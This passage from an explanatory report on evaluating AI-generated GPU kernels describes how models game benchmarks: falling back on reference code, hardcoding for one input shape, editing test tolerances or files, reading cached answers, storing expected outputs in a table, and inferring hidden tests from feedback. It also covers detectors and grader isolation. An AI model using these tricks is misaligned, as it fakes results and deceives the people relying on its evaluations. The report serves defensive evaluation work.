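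Baselines from production software are harder to beat. On FastKernels, a 2026 benchmark from the data company Snowflake, the strongest agent's kernels ran at 0.94x the speed of the code already in use, according to the AI company Turing.

### Flagging implausible speedups

KernelBench's *Evaluation* tells users to be "always paranoid" about very good results and calls any speedup above 2x highly unlikely, because engineers and compilers are already good at optimizing kernels. The benchmark's evaluation script now prints a warning when a speedup is excessive. This check takes almost no effort and would have flagged Sakana AI's 150x kernel before publication.

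The right threshold for flagging a speedup depends on the baseline. GPT-5.5's fused GELU kernel was legitimately 8.5 times as fast as eager PyTorch, while on the enlarged ReLU task no speedup above 1.8x is possible. A fixed threshold of 5x would have flagged the GELU kernel and missed all three false speedups from the GPU MODE competition, which were 1.7x, 2.5x and 3.9x. Where a hardware limit is available, the harness can set a separate threshold for each task.

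## Inspecting submitted code and protecting the grader

A submission can pass all the checks described so far without containing a new kernel. If it just calls PyTorch, its output is correct, the timing covers the whole computation, and the speedup is about 1x, which is within hardware limits. An evaluator has to read the code or watch which parts of it run to find out that there is no new kernel.

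### Correct programs without a new kernel

Baronio and colleagues ran into this problem in 2025, in their early experiments for Kevin. They started with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often ran the reference instead of writing a kernel. It had several ways of doing this:

- It copied the reference's PyTorch code into its answer.
- It used a try-except statement, which tells Python what to do after an error. If the model's own kernel failed, the program fell back on PyTorch.
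- It defined its class as a child of the reference class. A child class in Python inherits its parent's methods, so it could do the whole task with no code of its own.

The scoring formula made copying the reference the better strategy for a model that is still learning. A copy is correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, so it scores 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. A real kernel that is correct but takes twice as long scores only 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

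Giving copies a lower score would not have helped much. In one version of the training, the model wrote 16 answers per task, and the training rescaled each answer's reward by the group's mean and standard deviation, as in CUDA-L1. Suppose 15 answers fail and score 0, and the sixteenth is a copy. The copy's rescaled reward is the square root of 15, or about 3.9, whether it scored 1.3 or 0.1, so it has to score 0 to lose its advantage.

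The team therefore switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, which could write enough correct kernels to learn from. The team also checked the text of each answer before compiling it, and gave a score of 0 to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. All the computation had to be in CUDA code.

The second rule addressed a subtler problem with the stronger model, QwQ-32B. On Level 2 tasks, the model wrote kernels for simple operations such as ReLU and left the slow convolution to PyTorch. If the convolution takes 9 milliseconds and the ReLU takes 1, even removing the ReLU's time gives a speedup of only 10/9, or 1.11x. That still counts as beating PyTorch, although the model has not optimized the convolution, which takes most of the time.

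### KernelBench's pattern checker

KernelBench adopted similar rules in January 2026. In *Static Kernel Code Checker*, the maintainer simonguozirui (2025) proposed a program that searches a submission's text for suspicious patterns without running it. These patterns include fallbacks, inheritance from the reference, high-level PyTorch operations and a switch to a less precise number format. The program also checks that the code uses features of the language it is supposed to be written in, such as CUDA or Triton (a Python-based language for GPU kernels). It needs no GPU, so it can scan large collections of old kernels quickly.

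Every submission is a PyTorch module whose weights are PyTorch parameters, so banning PyTorch entirely would reject them all. The checker allows these uses and looks for layers that compute something, such as `nn.Linear` and `nn.Conv2d`.

Even this narrower rule can reject good engineering. PyTorch's matrix multiplication is already heavily tuned, so the fastest program may call it unchanged and fuse only the small steps around it. simonguozirui calls such mixed programs more practical if the aim is a better system, but suggests requiring custom kernels throughout if the aim is to train a model or measure its ability. A strict setting would also reject CUDA-L1's one-line PyTorch solution to the diagonal-matrix task. A try-except statement can also be legitimate, for example when a program uses special instructions on new chips and a slower method on old ones.

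Users can set the checker to treat each group of patterns as an error or only as a warning. It was off by default when it was merged. One reviewer, alexzhang13, had asked for the checks to be optional, particularly for the complete networks of Level 3, where avoiding PyTorch altogether may be too hard.

A text search also can't show which code runs. Scaling Intelligence Lab has seen submissions that contain a real CUDA kernel but never call it, while a PyTorch operation computes the result. The unused kernel still satisfies the rule that CUDA code must be present. Other submissions may hide what they do, like the ones on NVIDIA's benchmark with machine code inside text strings.

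Another reviewer of the checker, PaliC, suggested stronger methods. The harness could replace each forbidden PyTorch function with one that raises an error, which would catch a call even if the search missed it. It could parse the code into a syntax tree, where a real try-except statement can be told apart from the same words in a comment. For Triton, it could check whether the submitted kernel runs and takes up most of the running time. simonguozirui liked the last idea but left it for later, and warned that the pattern checker could not replace runtime checks.

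### Language models as reviewers

Fixed rules cover only tricks someone has thought of. A language model can read the whole submission and judge what the code is for, which is sometimes obvious from the code but can't be detected by timing it. In the GPU MODE entry that combined 15 problems into one launch, Kernelboard found a condition that turned the trick off for large problems, where it would have hurt performance. That condition is hard to explain unless the agent knew where its speedup came from.

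In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI reports the accuracy of three such reviewers: 0.82 for the one that looks for compilation errors, 0.80 for memory errors and 0.73 for numerical errors. Guessing would give about 0.50. The company tuned each reviewer's prompt on 30 kernels, about half of them correct, by having another model rewrite it in response to the reviewer's mistakes.

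These samples are small. If a reviewer judges 22 of 30 kernels correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 0.56 to 0.86. A prompt also tends to score higher on the kernels used to tune it than on new ones. Sakana AI found that the prompts remained accurate on about 20 new kernels, but in a sample of that size a single kernel changes the measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

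The figures are good enough for the job Sakana AI gave these reviewers. Its system writes eight candidate kernels per round and sends the four with the most approving votes to the GPU, where compiling each one takes at least a minute. Rejecting a good kernel loses one candidate, and approving a bad one wastes only a little GPU time, because the ordinary correctness test still follows. The company reports that this filtering raised the share of kernels that passed the test by up to 30 percent.

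None of the three reviewers was tuned to look for deliberate exploits, so their results are very little evidence of how well they catch such exploits. For example, the softmax kernel that ignored its convolution and returned a constant compiles, uses memory properly and gives the right numbers, so all three reviewers would probably approve it.

DeepReinforce built a reviewer for exploits. When the reward jumped during CUDA-L1's training, a second model, DeepSeek-R1, checked the code for cheating. The team kept a database of known cases and gave the reviewer the three most similar ones with each new kernel. Li and colleagues report that the reviewer caught more than 60 percent of the cheating. That is useful for cleaning up data but weak protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 40 percent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in five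 attempts would be 92 percent. And since only a jump in the reward triggers a review, an exploit with a modest speedup may never be reviewed.

Later training systems combine several kinds of check. TritonRL, which trains models to write Triton code, first applies rules to see whether the answer contains a Triton kernel or relies on PyTorch modules. A language model then judges whether the code implements the task. The answer must also compile and give the right output. The rules are predictable and take little compute, while the model is meant to catch problems such as hardcoded results, which take some understanding of the task to detect.

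*Dr. Kernel* (2026) also uses evidence from running the code. Its training environment, KernelGYM, checks for reward hacking, and the project separately addresses "lazy optimization", in which a model produces correct but trivial kernels with no meaningful speedup. To discourage this, the team uses a profiler to record how long each kernel runs, and bases part of the reward on the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. In the convolution example, a kernel that replaces only the ReLU would account for about a tenth of the time. The profiler can measure this share without anyone having to interpret the code. A low share doesn't prove lazy optimization, though, because a very fast kernel also takes up less time.

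*Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes another combination of defenses for kernels written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Fixed rules screen out known shortcuts, a language model reviews the code, and the reward stops growing at a speedup of 3x. The cap limits the damage from a missed exploit, because a false 50x speedup gets no more reward than a real 3x speedup.

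A model reviewer can also flag honest code as reward hacking. METR ran a challenge that asked participants to write a fast kernel for an unusual running sum, with Claude judging whether each submission was reward hacking. In *reward hacking false positives*, Johnson describes starting from a correct solution, optimizing it step by step with Claude's help, and having honest kernels flagged. This is one participant's account of his own work, so it gives no error rate. But the failure is plausible, because many exploits work by skipping computation, and good optimization often skips computation that turns out to be unnecessary.

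Safeguards still varied widely in late 2026. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) compares those that developers of kernel-writing systems had described by 9 November. ForgeKernel rejects submissions that delegate the work to the reference. The only safeguard the paper lists for a joint project by Cursor and NVIDIA is the benchmark's own rule against results beyond the hardware limit, which would not catch a program that calls an existing library. The paper lists none for AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection.

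### KernelGuard in a live competition

The largest published test of layered checks took place on *KernelBot*, GPU MODE's competition platform, where people and AI agents submit kernels. The organisers release all the submissions under an open licence after each competition. The evaluation code is also public, so participants can study how the scoring works.

Baslak and colleagues added a defence called KernelGuard during three AMD competitions. These were probably the first phase of the contest described in AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026), which had $1.1 million in total prizes. *Fused mxfp4 quantization & matmul kernel on the AMD MI355X* (averne, 2026) lists three tasks for that phase: a matrix multiplication in a 4-bit format, a mixture-of-experts layer and a type of attention. Participants had to beat kernels from AMD's library.

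KernelGuard checks submissions in three ways. It uses fixed rules, initially written by experts, to recognise exploits in the code. It compares the running time with a hardware limit, set conservatively so that an unusually good kernel isn't flagged. It also uses a language model that can investigate a submission with tools. When the model is highly confident that it has found an exploit, its finding becomes a new fixed rule. The next submission with the same trick then fails a check that takes little compute, and people can read the rule to see why.

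This matters at the competition's scale. Over 32 days, participants sent in 182,798 submissions, or about four a minute, and a long investigation of each one would be slow and expensive. The results were:

| | Submissions | Hacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KernelGuard | 141,800 | 4,889 | 3.45% |
| After KernelGuard | 40,998 | 152 | 0.37% |

At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about 1,414 hacked submissions instead of 152. The sample is far too big for this drop to be chance. KernelGuard probably caused much of it, but there was no control group, and some participants may have stopped cheating for other reasons or changed their approach as the competitions went on. Exploits that nobody recognised would also count as honest submissions in both periods.

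For the same reason, the two percentages are not detection rates. Calculating one would require inspecting a random sample of submissions independently of KernelGuard and counting how many of the real exploits it had flagged.

The percentages also don't give a false-alarm rate, which matters more as cheating gets rarer. Suppose 0.37 percent of submissions are cheats, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1 percent of the legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 submissions, it would flag 37 cheats and about 100 legitimate kernels, so nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong. Flagged participants need a way to appeal because prize money is at stake.

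The published code, *KernelGuard*, has settings for this trade-off. The default profile is meant for normal use, and a strict profile flags more submissions for review. It can also compare its old and new results with submissions reviewed by hand, which helps the developers notice when a new rule starts to reject legitimate code.

Because the detector is public, anyone can run it on a kernel before submitting it. This helps honest participants find and fix false alarms, but it also lets a cheating agent keep rewriting its code until the detector no longer flags it. The published rules therefore can't be the only defence, and KernelGuard's model reviewer and hardware limits remain useful even when a rule covers every known trick.

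### Audits on KernelBench-Hard

People can inspect every result when a benchmark is small. *KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) contains seven difficult problems for AI agents and 84 published transcripts showing how the agents reached their solutions. A kernel must pass a correctness test before it gets a score. The score is the share of the chip's peak speed that the kernel reaches, so a slow reference can't inflate it.

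Arledge acknowledges that two of the seven problems still reward the wrong thing. One asks for a matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Agents could instead convert the numbers to BF16, a 16-bit format, and still reach about 80 to 90 percent of peak. The judge model catches some of these solutions but not all.

The other problem requires a softmax with Kahan compensation, a method that keeps track of what rounding loses. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216 twice in single precision, rounding loses both 1s. Kahan's method stores the first lost 1 and adds it back at the next step, which gives the correct 16,777,218. Some agents left out the compensation, which made their code about twice as fast. The code still passed the test because the error shows only for extreme values that the test inputs did not include.

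In both cases, the code breaks an explicit instruction about how to do the calculation, which the output test can't enforce. A reviewer can see from the code whether the compensation is there. But if the instruction matters in practice, it would be better to add test inputs on which the missing step changes the answer, because that check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

Arledge later described his audits in a funding application on Manifund, *KernelBench an independent benchmark for AI automated GPU kernel engineering*. Every result must pass a review for reward hacking, done with help from a judge model, before it goes on the leaderboard, and he has disqualified several impressive-looking wins this way. He asked for $15,000 for six months, including $5,000 for his own time, most of which he spends reviewing results. That is affordable for one leaderboard, but the method would not scale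 to thousands of submissions a day.

Reviews like these also let evaluators report honesty and skill separately. The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts* quotes Arledge on a new version of Moonshot's coding model: "K2.7 is more honest but not more capable." A leaderboard that only counted high scores could have shown the same change as a decline.

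### Keeping the grader out of reach

All these reviews depend on the test being intact. In KernelBench-Hard's published layout, each problem has one folder with the reference, the correctness test, the timing program and a settings file that contains the tolerance. Users following the instructions for running a problem put their solution in the same folder. This is convenient for a programmer trying out a kernel, but an AI agent with write access to that folder could change the test.

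The tolerance, which is the permitted difference between a kernel's output and the correct value, is an especially easy target because a small edit can make the test meaningless. If the correct value is 2.00 and the tolerance is 0.03, a kernel that returns 0 fails. Raising the tolerance to 10 lets that kernel pass, along with nearly any other. The comparison still runs normally, and a reviewer who reads only the submitted kernel won't see the edit.

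The simplest protection is to separate practice from scoring. The agent can use, and even break, its own copy of the tests. When the agent finishes, the evaluator takes only the solution file and scores it with a clean copy of the tests on a machine the agent never had access to. Comparing the two copies afterwards shows whether the agent tampered with its own.

Protecting the files is not enough if the submission runs in the same process as the grader, because Python code in that process can change the tolerance after the grader has loaded it into memory. A separate process that never loads the submission should therefore compare the outputs. It should accept the submission's output only as plain numbers, because opening some Python file formats can run code.

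The expected outputs need the same protection. A harness may save them to disk to avoid rerunning the reference for every submission. If the submission can read that file, it can return the right answers without computing anything, even for new random inputs if their answers are in the file too. Recycled GPU memory accidentally had the same effect in February 2025. The harness should store the answers where the submission has no permission to read them, or calculate them only after the submission has finished.

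A timer is harder to isolate because it has to run alongside the kernel. Lin and colleagues check for altered timing functions and run submissions in a subprocess. A second clock outside the subprocess can cross-check the measured times.

*CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, makes this separation part of its specification. The submitted kernel must be the code that the benchmark measures, it must stay on the intended chip, its outputs must exist and pass validation for every test case, and the evaluator must control the measurement. The benchmark's developers publish these principles but not the details of what triggers an alarm. This makes it harder to tune a cheat against the detector than with KernelGuard's public rules, but outsiders can't check whether the alarms are fair. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, too, the agent only optimizes the kernel, and the framework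 does all the measuring.

Evaluators can also test the grader by attacking it. KernelBench's developers keep a set of known cheating kernels and run them against the evaluation code to check that it still catches them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the search for new exploits by repeatedly attacking a benchmark's grader and then repairing it.

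## Random inputs, unseen shapes and hidden tests

Even when nobody can tamper with the grader, it checks a kernel only on the inputs it generates. Testing more inputs helps catch only some bugs.

### What more trials can find

If a bug shows on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent trials all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If a bug appears on 1 percent of random inputs, going from KernelBench's five trials to 1,000, as the CUDA-L1 team did, cuts the chance of missing it from 95 percent to 0.004 percent. When the kernel and the reference each take 10 milliseconds, 1,000 trials use about 20 seconds of GPU time. This is fine for a final check but slow for a search that tries thousands of kernels.

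Extra trials add little for operations that process each number separately. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU task has 1.6 billion input values, so a bug affecting one value in a million would produce about 1,600 wrong outputs in the first trial.

Running more trials doesn't help if the test's inputs never trigger the bug. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a case that comes close, from the kernels Sakana AI published in February 2025. The task runs a convolution, takes the smallest value across 16 channels, adds up columns of 64 of these values and applies GELU, which turns very negative numbers into almost exactly zero. Because of a wrong loop bound, the kernel added up only half of each column.

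On the usual inputs, the smallest values lie mostly between −0.4 and −0.1. Half a column might therefore add up to −7 and a full column to −14, and GELU turns both into nearly zero. The outputs would differ by more than KernelBench's tolerance only if the half-column sum rose above about −2.7. When Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 output positions, that sum never rose above −3.7. If the convolution's outputs were a tenth as large, the two sums would be −0.7 and −1.4, GELU would give −0.17 and −0.11, and the first trial would expose the bug.

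### An overflow that normal inputs never cause

Softmax raises e to the power of each input. The largest number FP32 can hold is about 3.4 × 10^38, which is less than e^89, so a kernel that follows the formula literally turns the input [100, 101, 102] into three infinities. It then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN.

A carefully written kernel first subtracts the largest input from all of them, which gives [−2, −1, 0]. The powers of e are then 0.135, 0.368 and 1, and the shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The subtraction doesn't change the answer, because it divides the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number.

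A kernel without the subtraction passes every test on standard normal inputs. The chance that such an input exceeds 88 is less than 1 in 10^1,600, so running a thousand trials instead of five would not expose the fault. The test has to include large values on purpose. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), a proposal for specifying exactly what a kernel must do, suggests inputs that reach 50 above and below various centre points. With a centre of 100, the faulty kernel fails immediately.

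### Mixed input distributions

With KernelBench v0.1, the Scaling Intelligence Lab introduced `torch.rand_mix`, which draws inputs from a pool of distributions. The pool includes the standard normal, a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, the Laplace distribution (which produces more extreme values than the normal), and the exponential and lognormal distributions, which produce only positive values.

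Of these five distributions, only the lognormal is likely to expose the softmax bug. About one in 275,000 of its values is large enough to overflow, so a tensor of 10 million numbers would contain around 36 such values. For the exponential and Laplace distributions, the chance per value is below 1 in 10^38. The function is also optional, and the lab says its tasks use standard normal inputs by default, so the pool helps only evaluators who switch to it.

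Standard normal inputs can hide ordinary mistakes too. RMSNorm, a common normalization, divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square, and an AI-written kernel may omit the root. In a row of a million standard normal numbers, the mean square is typically within 0.2 percent of 1, so dividing by it instead of its root changes the outputs by only about 0.1 percent, and the faulty kernel passes. With inputs three times as large, the mean square is about 9 and its root about 3, so each output is about a third of the correct value.

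### Planted errors and awkward shapes

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 15 correct kernels and nine with planted errors modelled on known mistakes of language models. Each kernel ran on 30 random inputs of varying shapes in each of two number formats. The reference used double precision (FP64), which keeps 53 binary digits instead of 24, so its own rounding hardly mattered. The test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty attention kernel, repeated the test on five types of GPU, and got the same verdicts on each.

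Several of the paper's nine faulty kernels would probably fail a test with one fixed shape, like KernelBench's, though the paper claims all nine would pass. One leaves out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, so for an input of 1 it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, which KernelBench's tolerance would reject. A companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), found that seven ways of choosing inputs all caught this error and four others every time. Sarkar also acknowledges that the planted errors can't show how often real models make such mistakes.

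The experiments are more informative about errors that depend on the input's shape. One faulty softmax kernel loads each row into a block of fixed length and fills any unused places with 0 instead of minus infinity. For the row [1, 2, 3] in a block of four, the extra 0 adds e^0 = 1 to the total, so the largest output is 0.644 instead of 0.665. A row of 256 fills its block exactly, so the kernel needs no padding and gives the right answer. This kernel failed 13 of 30 runs on mixed shapes and none of 10 on regular ones.

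The companion paper compared the input strategies on 26 kernels, with eight runs per kernel for each strategy:

| Test inputs | Runs of faulty kernels flagged | Runs of correct kernels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular lengths (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Each kernel's own mix of lengths | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary lengths (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
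| Extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Most of the false alarms in the last two rows probably come from how the test program handled NaN. If an input contains NaN, a correct kernel often has to return NaN, as the reference does. The test program flagged any NaN in the output without checking whether the reference had one in the same place. Counting matching NaNs as agreement should remove these false alarms, though it might also lower the number of faulty kernels that the strategy appears to catch.

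Boundary lengths are easy to add, but they can't replace ordinary ones. They exposed an error in an attention kernel in only two of eight runs, compared with four of eight for the default mix. That is a difference of just two runs, but it makes sense to test both kinds of shape.

### Four hidden versions of each input

For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues kept the input shapes fixed and varied the values. A kernel has to pass hidden tests on four versions of the inputs: unchanged, and multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They used the same four versions to find constant tasks. They gave each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot five attempts per task and kept the fastest correct kernel.

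GPT-5.5's answer to the ReLU task shows most clearly why such tests are needed. The task's inputs all lay between 0 and 1, where ReLU changes nothing. The submission checked whether the input had the benchmark's exact shape, 4096 by 393,216, and if so returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374x. For any other shape, it ran a real ReLU kernel.

Testing this submission on new shapes would have made it look legitimate, because each new shape would have triggered the genuine kernel. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed it immediately. Standard normal inputs, about half of which are negative, would also have exposed it, as would a comparison with the hardware limit for this task.

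On 35 of the 250 tasks, the hidden tests rejected at least one model's kernel that had passed the standard test. Twenty-six of these tasks were in Level 1, where simple operations make shortcuts easy. GPT-5.5's mean speedup on that level fell from 1.37x to 1.17x. Across all levels, its speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, but most of that drop came from letting the PyTorch reference use the faster TF32 format.

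Some of the rejected kernels contained unintentional numerical errors. One GroupNorm kernel computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which takes a single pass over the data. The formula is mathematically correct, but it subtracts two numbers that can be large and nearly equal. For the values 10,000 and 10,001, the true variance is 0.25. The two terms are both close to 100 million, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so the result could be 0 or 8. Subtracting the mean from each value before squaring avoids this problem, because the squared numbers are then only −0.5 and 0.5. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but it reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size.

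### Wrong kernels that still pass

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review the code of 453 kernels that had passed all four tests and beaten PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, of which Zhang and colleagues judged four to be hacks and two to be legitimate.

One of the four computes the hinge loss, an average of max(0, 1 − p × t) over a large matrix of predictions p. Each column has its own target t, which is 1 or −1. The kernel applied the targets to the rows instead. Since the predictions are random and independent, the average is nearly the same either way, and more random inputs would only repeat that result. A small structured input shows the difference. If the predictions are [1, 0] in both rows and the targets are 1 and −1, the correct loss is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5, but the kernel returns (0 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.

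Another kernel is less clearly a hack, though Zhang and colleagues count it as one. The task asks for the running product of each row, and the kernel stops as soon as the product has rounded to exactly zero, leaving the remaining outputs at zero. This gives the right answer unless an infinity or NaN follows, because zero times any finite number is zero. But the 4.3x speedup depends on the test inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, so the product rounds to zero after about 150 of 32,768 steps. On numbers close to 1 the kernel would have to go much further, and the hidden tests would not reveal this because they measure speed only on the standard inputs.

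More than four of the kernels are probably wrong. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions that stay within the tolerance on the test inputs.

To fix the four hacks, Zhang and colleagues removed the input generator and the exact dimensions from the prompt and had the models try again. The new kernels no longer contained the shortcuts. This method needs a handwritten description of the inputs for each task, so they used it only for those four.

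### Kernels written for one shape

Removing the dimensions from the prompt also has a drawback, because good kernels often depend on them. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel with a fixed loop length of 64 for a layer with exactly 64 channels. The fixed length lets the compiler write out all 64 steps in advance and keep the intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing with other shapes would put this kind of optimization at a disadvantage, so their hidden tests keep the original shapes.

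They are right that a kernel for one shape can be useful, since a deployed model may use the same shape billions of times. But given a layer with 128 channels, this kernel would ignore the last 64 without raising an error and return a wrong answer, which is why both reviewing models flagged it.

Veit reasonably proposes that each kernel come with a written contract stating, among other things, which inputs it accepts, how far its output may differ from a named reference, and how to test it. The kernel's author may claim a single shape or a wide range, but the test must cover every shape claimed, including those the benchmark doesn't use.

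Veit's example is an attention kernel that supports head dimensions of 64, 128 and 256. The contract requires it to raise an error for any other dimension, such as 96, rather than return a wrong result. The test tries neighbouring values such as 63, 65, 127 and 129. By this standard, GPT-5.5's kernel needs only one extra line that rejects layers with more than 64 channels. The check runs once per call, so it adds almost no time.

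Veit also asks for evidence that the test itself works. Evaluators should run it on a correct kernel, an obviously broken one, and one that passes basic checks but violates the contract. To check shape coverage, the third kernel could be one that is correct on every benchmarked shape but wrong on the others, which a sufficiently strong test would reject.

Model-written kernels vary widely in how much speed they lose on new shapes. Sakana AI's kernels had to be correct on several shapes to pass robust-kbench, but the company's system optimized their speed for one shape at a time. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, kernels for layer normalization and for a linear layer with ReLU lost speed on shapes they had not been optimized for, while kernels for a ResNet block kept their advantage. The paper's experiment on new shapes found slower kernels,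 not wrong answers, although Veit cites it as evidence that kernels fail on untested shapes.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) gives more direct evidence on correctness by reporting the average share of test shapes that kernels from six models passed. The share was 100 percent for the nine easiest operations, 45.2 percent for attention and 22.2 percent for a fused mixture-of-experts layer in an 8-bit format. These averages don't separate kernels that fail on a few shapes from kernels that fail on all of them, so they can't show how many would have passed a test with one fixed shape.

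### A random check for any matrices

For matrix multiplication, an evaluator can avoid having to choose test inputs. Freivalds' algorithm, which Veit implemented for GPUs, checks a finished product C by multiplying it by a random vector r. If C equals A × B, then C × r must equal A × (B × r) for every r. The right-hand side needs only two matrix-vector multiplications, which is far less work than computing A × B again.

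Suppose the correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]] and a kernel returns 51 instead of 50. The check misses the error with r = (1, 0), which selects only the first column, but catches it with r = (0, 1), which selects the second. If each entry of r is randomly 0 or 1, the check has at least a 50% chance of catching any error in exact arithmetic. With ten independent random vectors, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 1,024, whatever the matrices contain.

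On an H100, checking with ten vectors added 8.1 percent to the time needed to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 FP32 matrices, and 0.48 percent at 32,768 by 32,768. A user could therefore check large products while a model is running. The check needs a tolerance for rounding, however, so it can miss small errors. In Veit's experiments, it caught every error of at least 1.5 times its threshold and none at or below half the threshold.

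### Self-improving agents and held-out scores

Hidden tests matter more when an agent can revise its kernel many times. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study that Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues include in *SpecBench* (2026), measured reward hacking on 43 KernelBench tasks. Agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 improved their kernels over 100 steps and saw only the speedup of the isolated kernel. The researchers then put each kernel into a full model and measured its training speed. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was faster in isolation but training got no faster, or failed.

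By that definition, 73.8 percent of the optimizations were reward hacking. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100, so longer searches mostly produced improvements that did not carry over.

"Hacking" is too strong a word for many of these cases, because the hidden score measures training speed rather than correctness. If an operation takes 2 percent of the training time and a legitimate kernel makes it 1.2 times as fast, training time falls by only about 0.3 percent, which can easily be too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Other kernels failed for more serious reasons, such as disabling the gradients that training needs. The 73.8 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat, though it is a good estimate of how often a speedup measured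 in isolation is misleading.

The researchers also had the agents review their own work for signs of hacking. When each step had a 15 percent chance of triggering a review, the hacking rate fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent. But with chances of 10 and 20 percent, the rate was 81.6 and 79.9 percent, and there is no obvious reason why only 15 percent should help. Reviews after each apparent improvement brought the rate down to 59.1 percent.

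*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that rewrites its own agents and selects them by their scores on other kinds of task. Later agents hacked less than earlier ones on 38 held-out combinations of a kernel and a training context. The results don't show which rewrites caused the change.

### How feedback reveals hidden tests

A test is no longer hidden once the kernel's author sees its results. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a single turn without feedback, and they warn that a model that learns which hidden tests it failed could change its kernel to pass them without fixing the bug.

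The ReLU task shows how little feedback this would take. Suppose an agent submits the kernel that returns its input unchanged and learns that it failed only the fourth test. The agent may guess that this test uses negative numbers. The fourth test has no positive values, and the other three have no negative ones. The agent could therefore write a kernel that checks a single nonzero input value, then returns the input if that value is positive and zeros if it is negative. This kernel would pass all four tests but be wrong on any input with both positive and negative values.

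Hidden test results can leak information even if the agent sees no details. If each wrong kernel has a 1 percent chance of passing the hidden tests by luck, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent wrong kernels will pass. A search that uses hidden test results to choose its next starting point is partly optimizing for those tests.

An agent that can see the test cases may not need to solve the task. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues asked an agent to write a C compiler. The agent stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table because its visible score was higher.

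Drawing new random values for every submission prevents a kernel from storing answers in this way, but not from returning the reference's leftover output. An agent can also still infer the distribution from repeated results, or read it if the test code is public, as it is for KernelBench-Verified. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each finished kernel and write inputs that target its assumptions, such as inputs with mixed signs for a kernel that reads only one value.

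The evaluator therefore needs different tests for the final score, not just a clean copy of the practice tests. The evaluator should run the final tests once, on the finished kernel, and replace them if the agent gets to try again after seeing the result.

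## Setting the numerical tolerance

Even with good inputs, a harness needs a limit on how far a kernel's output may differ from the reference. Requiring an exact match would reject correct kernels, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding, and the reference has rounding errors too.

A loose tolerance lets wrong kernels pass. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) describe two such kernels from their own KernelBench results. The task was a softmax over rows of 393,216 numbers, so a correct output averages about 0.0000025, and the tolerance was 0.01. One kernel took the softmax of each block of 1,024 numbers instead of the whole row. Its outputs were about 384 times too large, but it passed with a speedup of 1.74x, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel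 wrote only 0.3 percent of its output. They investigated it because its speedup of 283x was physically impossible.

### How large rounding errors get

Each entry of a matrix product is a dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. Every multiplication or addition can introduce a relative error of up to u, the unit roundoff. In FP32, u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. In FP16, a 16-bit format, it is 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The standard bound for a dot product of n terms is

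error ≤ nu / (1 − nu) × (|a_1 b_1| + … + |a_n b_n|)

and it holds only if nu is below 1.

This is a worst case. Higham and Mary (2019) point out in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* that an error can get this large only if every rounding error is as large as possible and goes in the same direction. They proved that if rounding errors are independent and average zero, a bound that grows with √n instead of n holds with high probability. Real rounding errors aren't fully independent, but *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) also derives a √n bound that doesn't assume independence.

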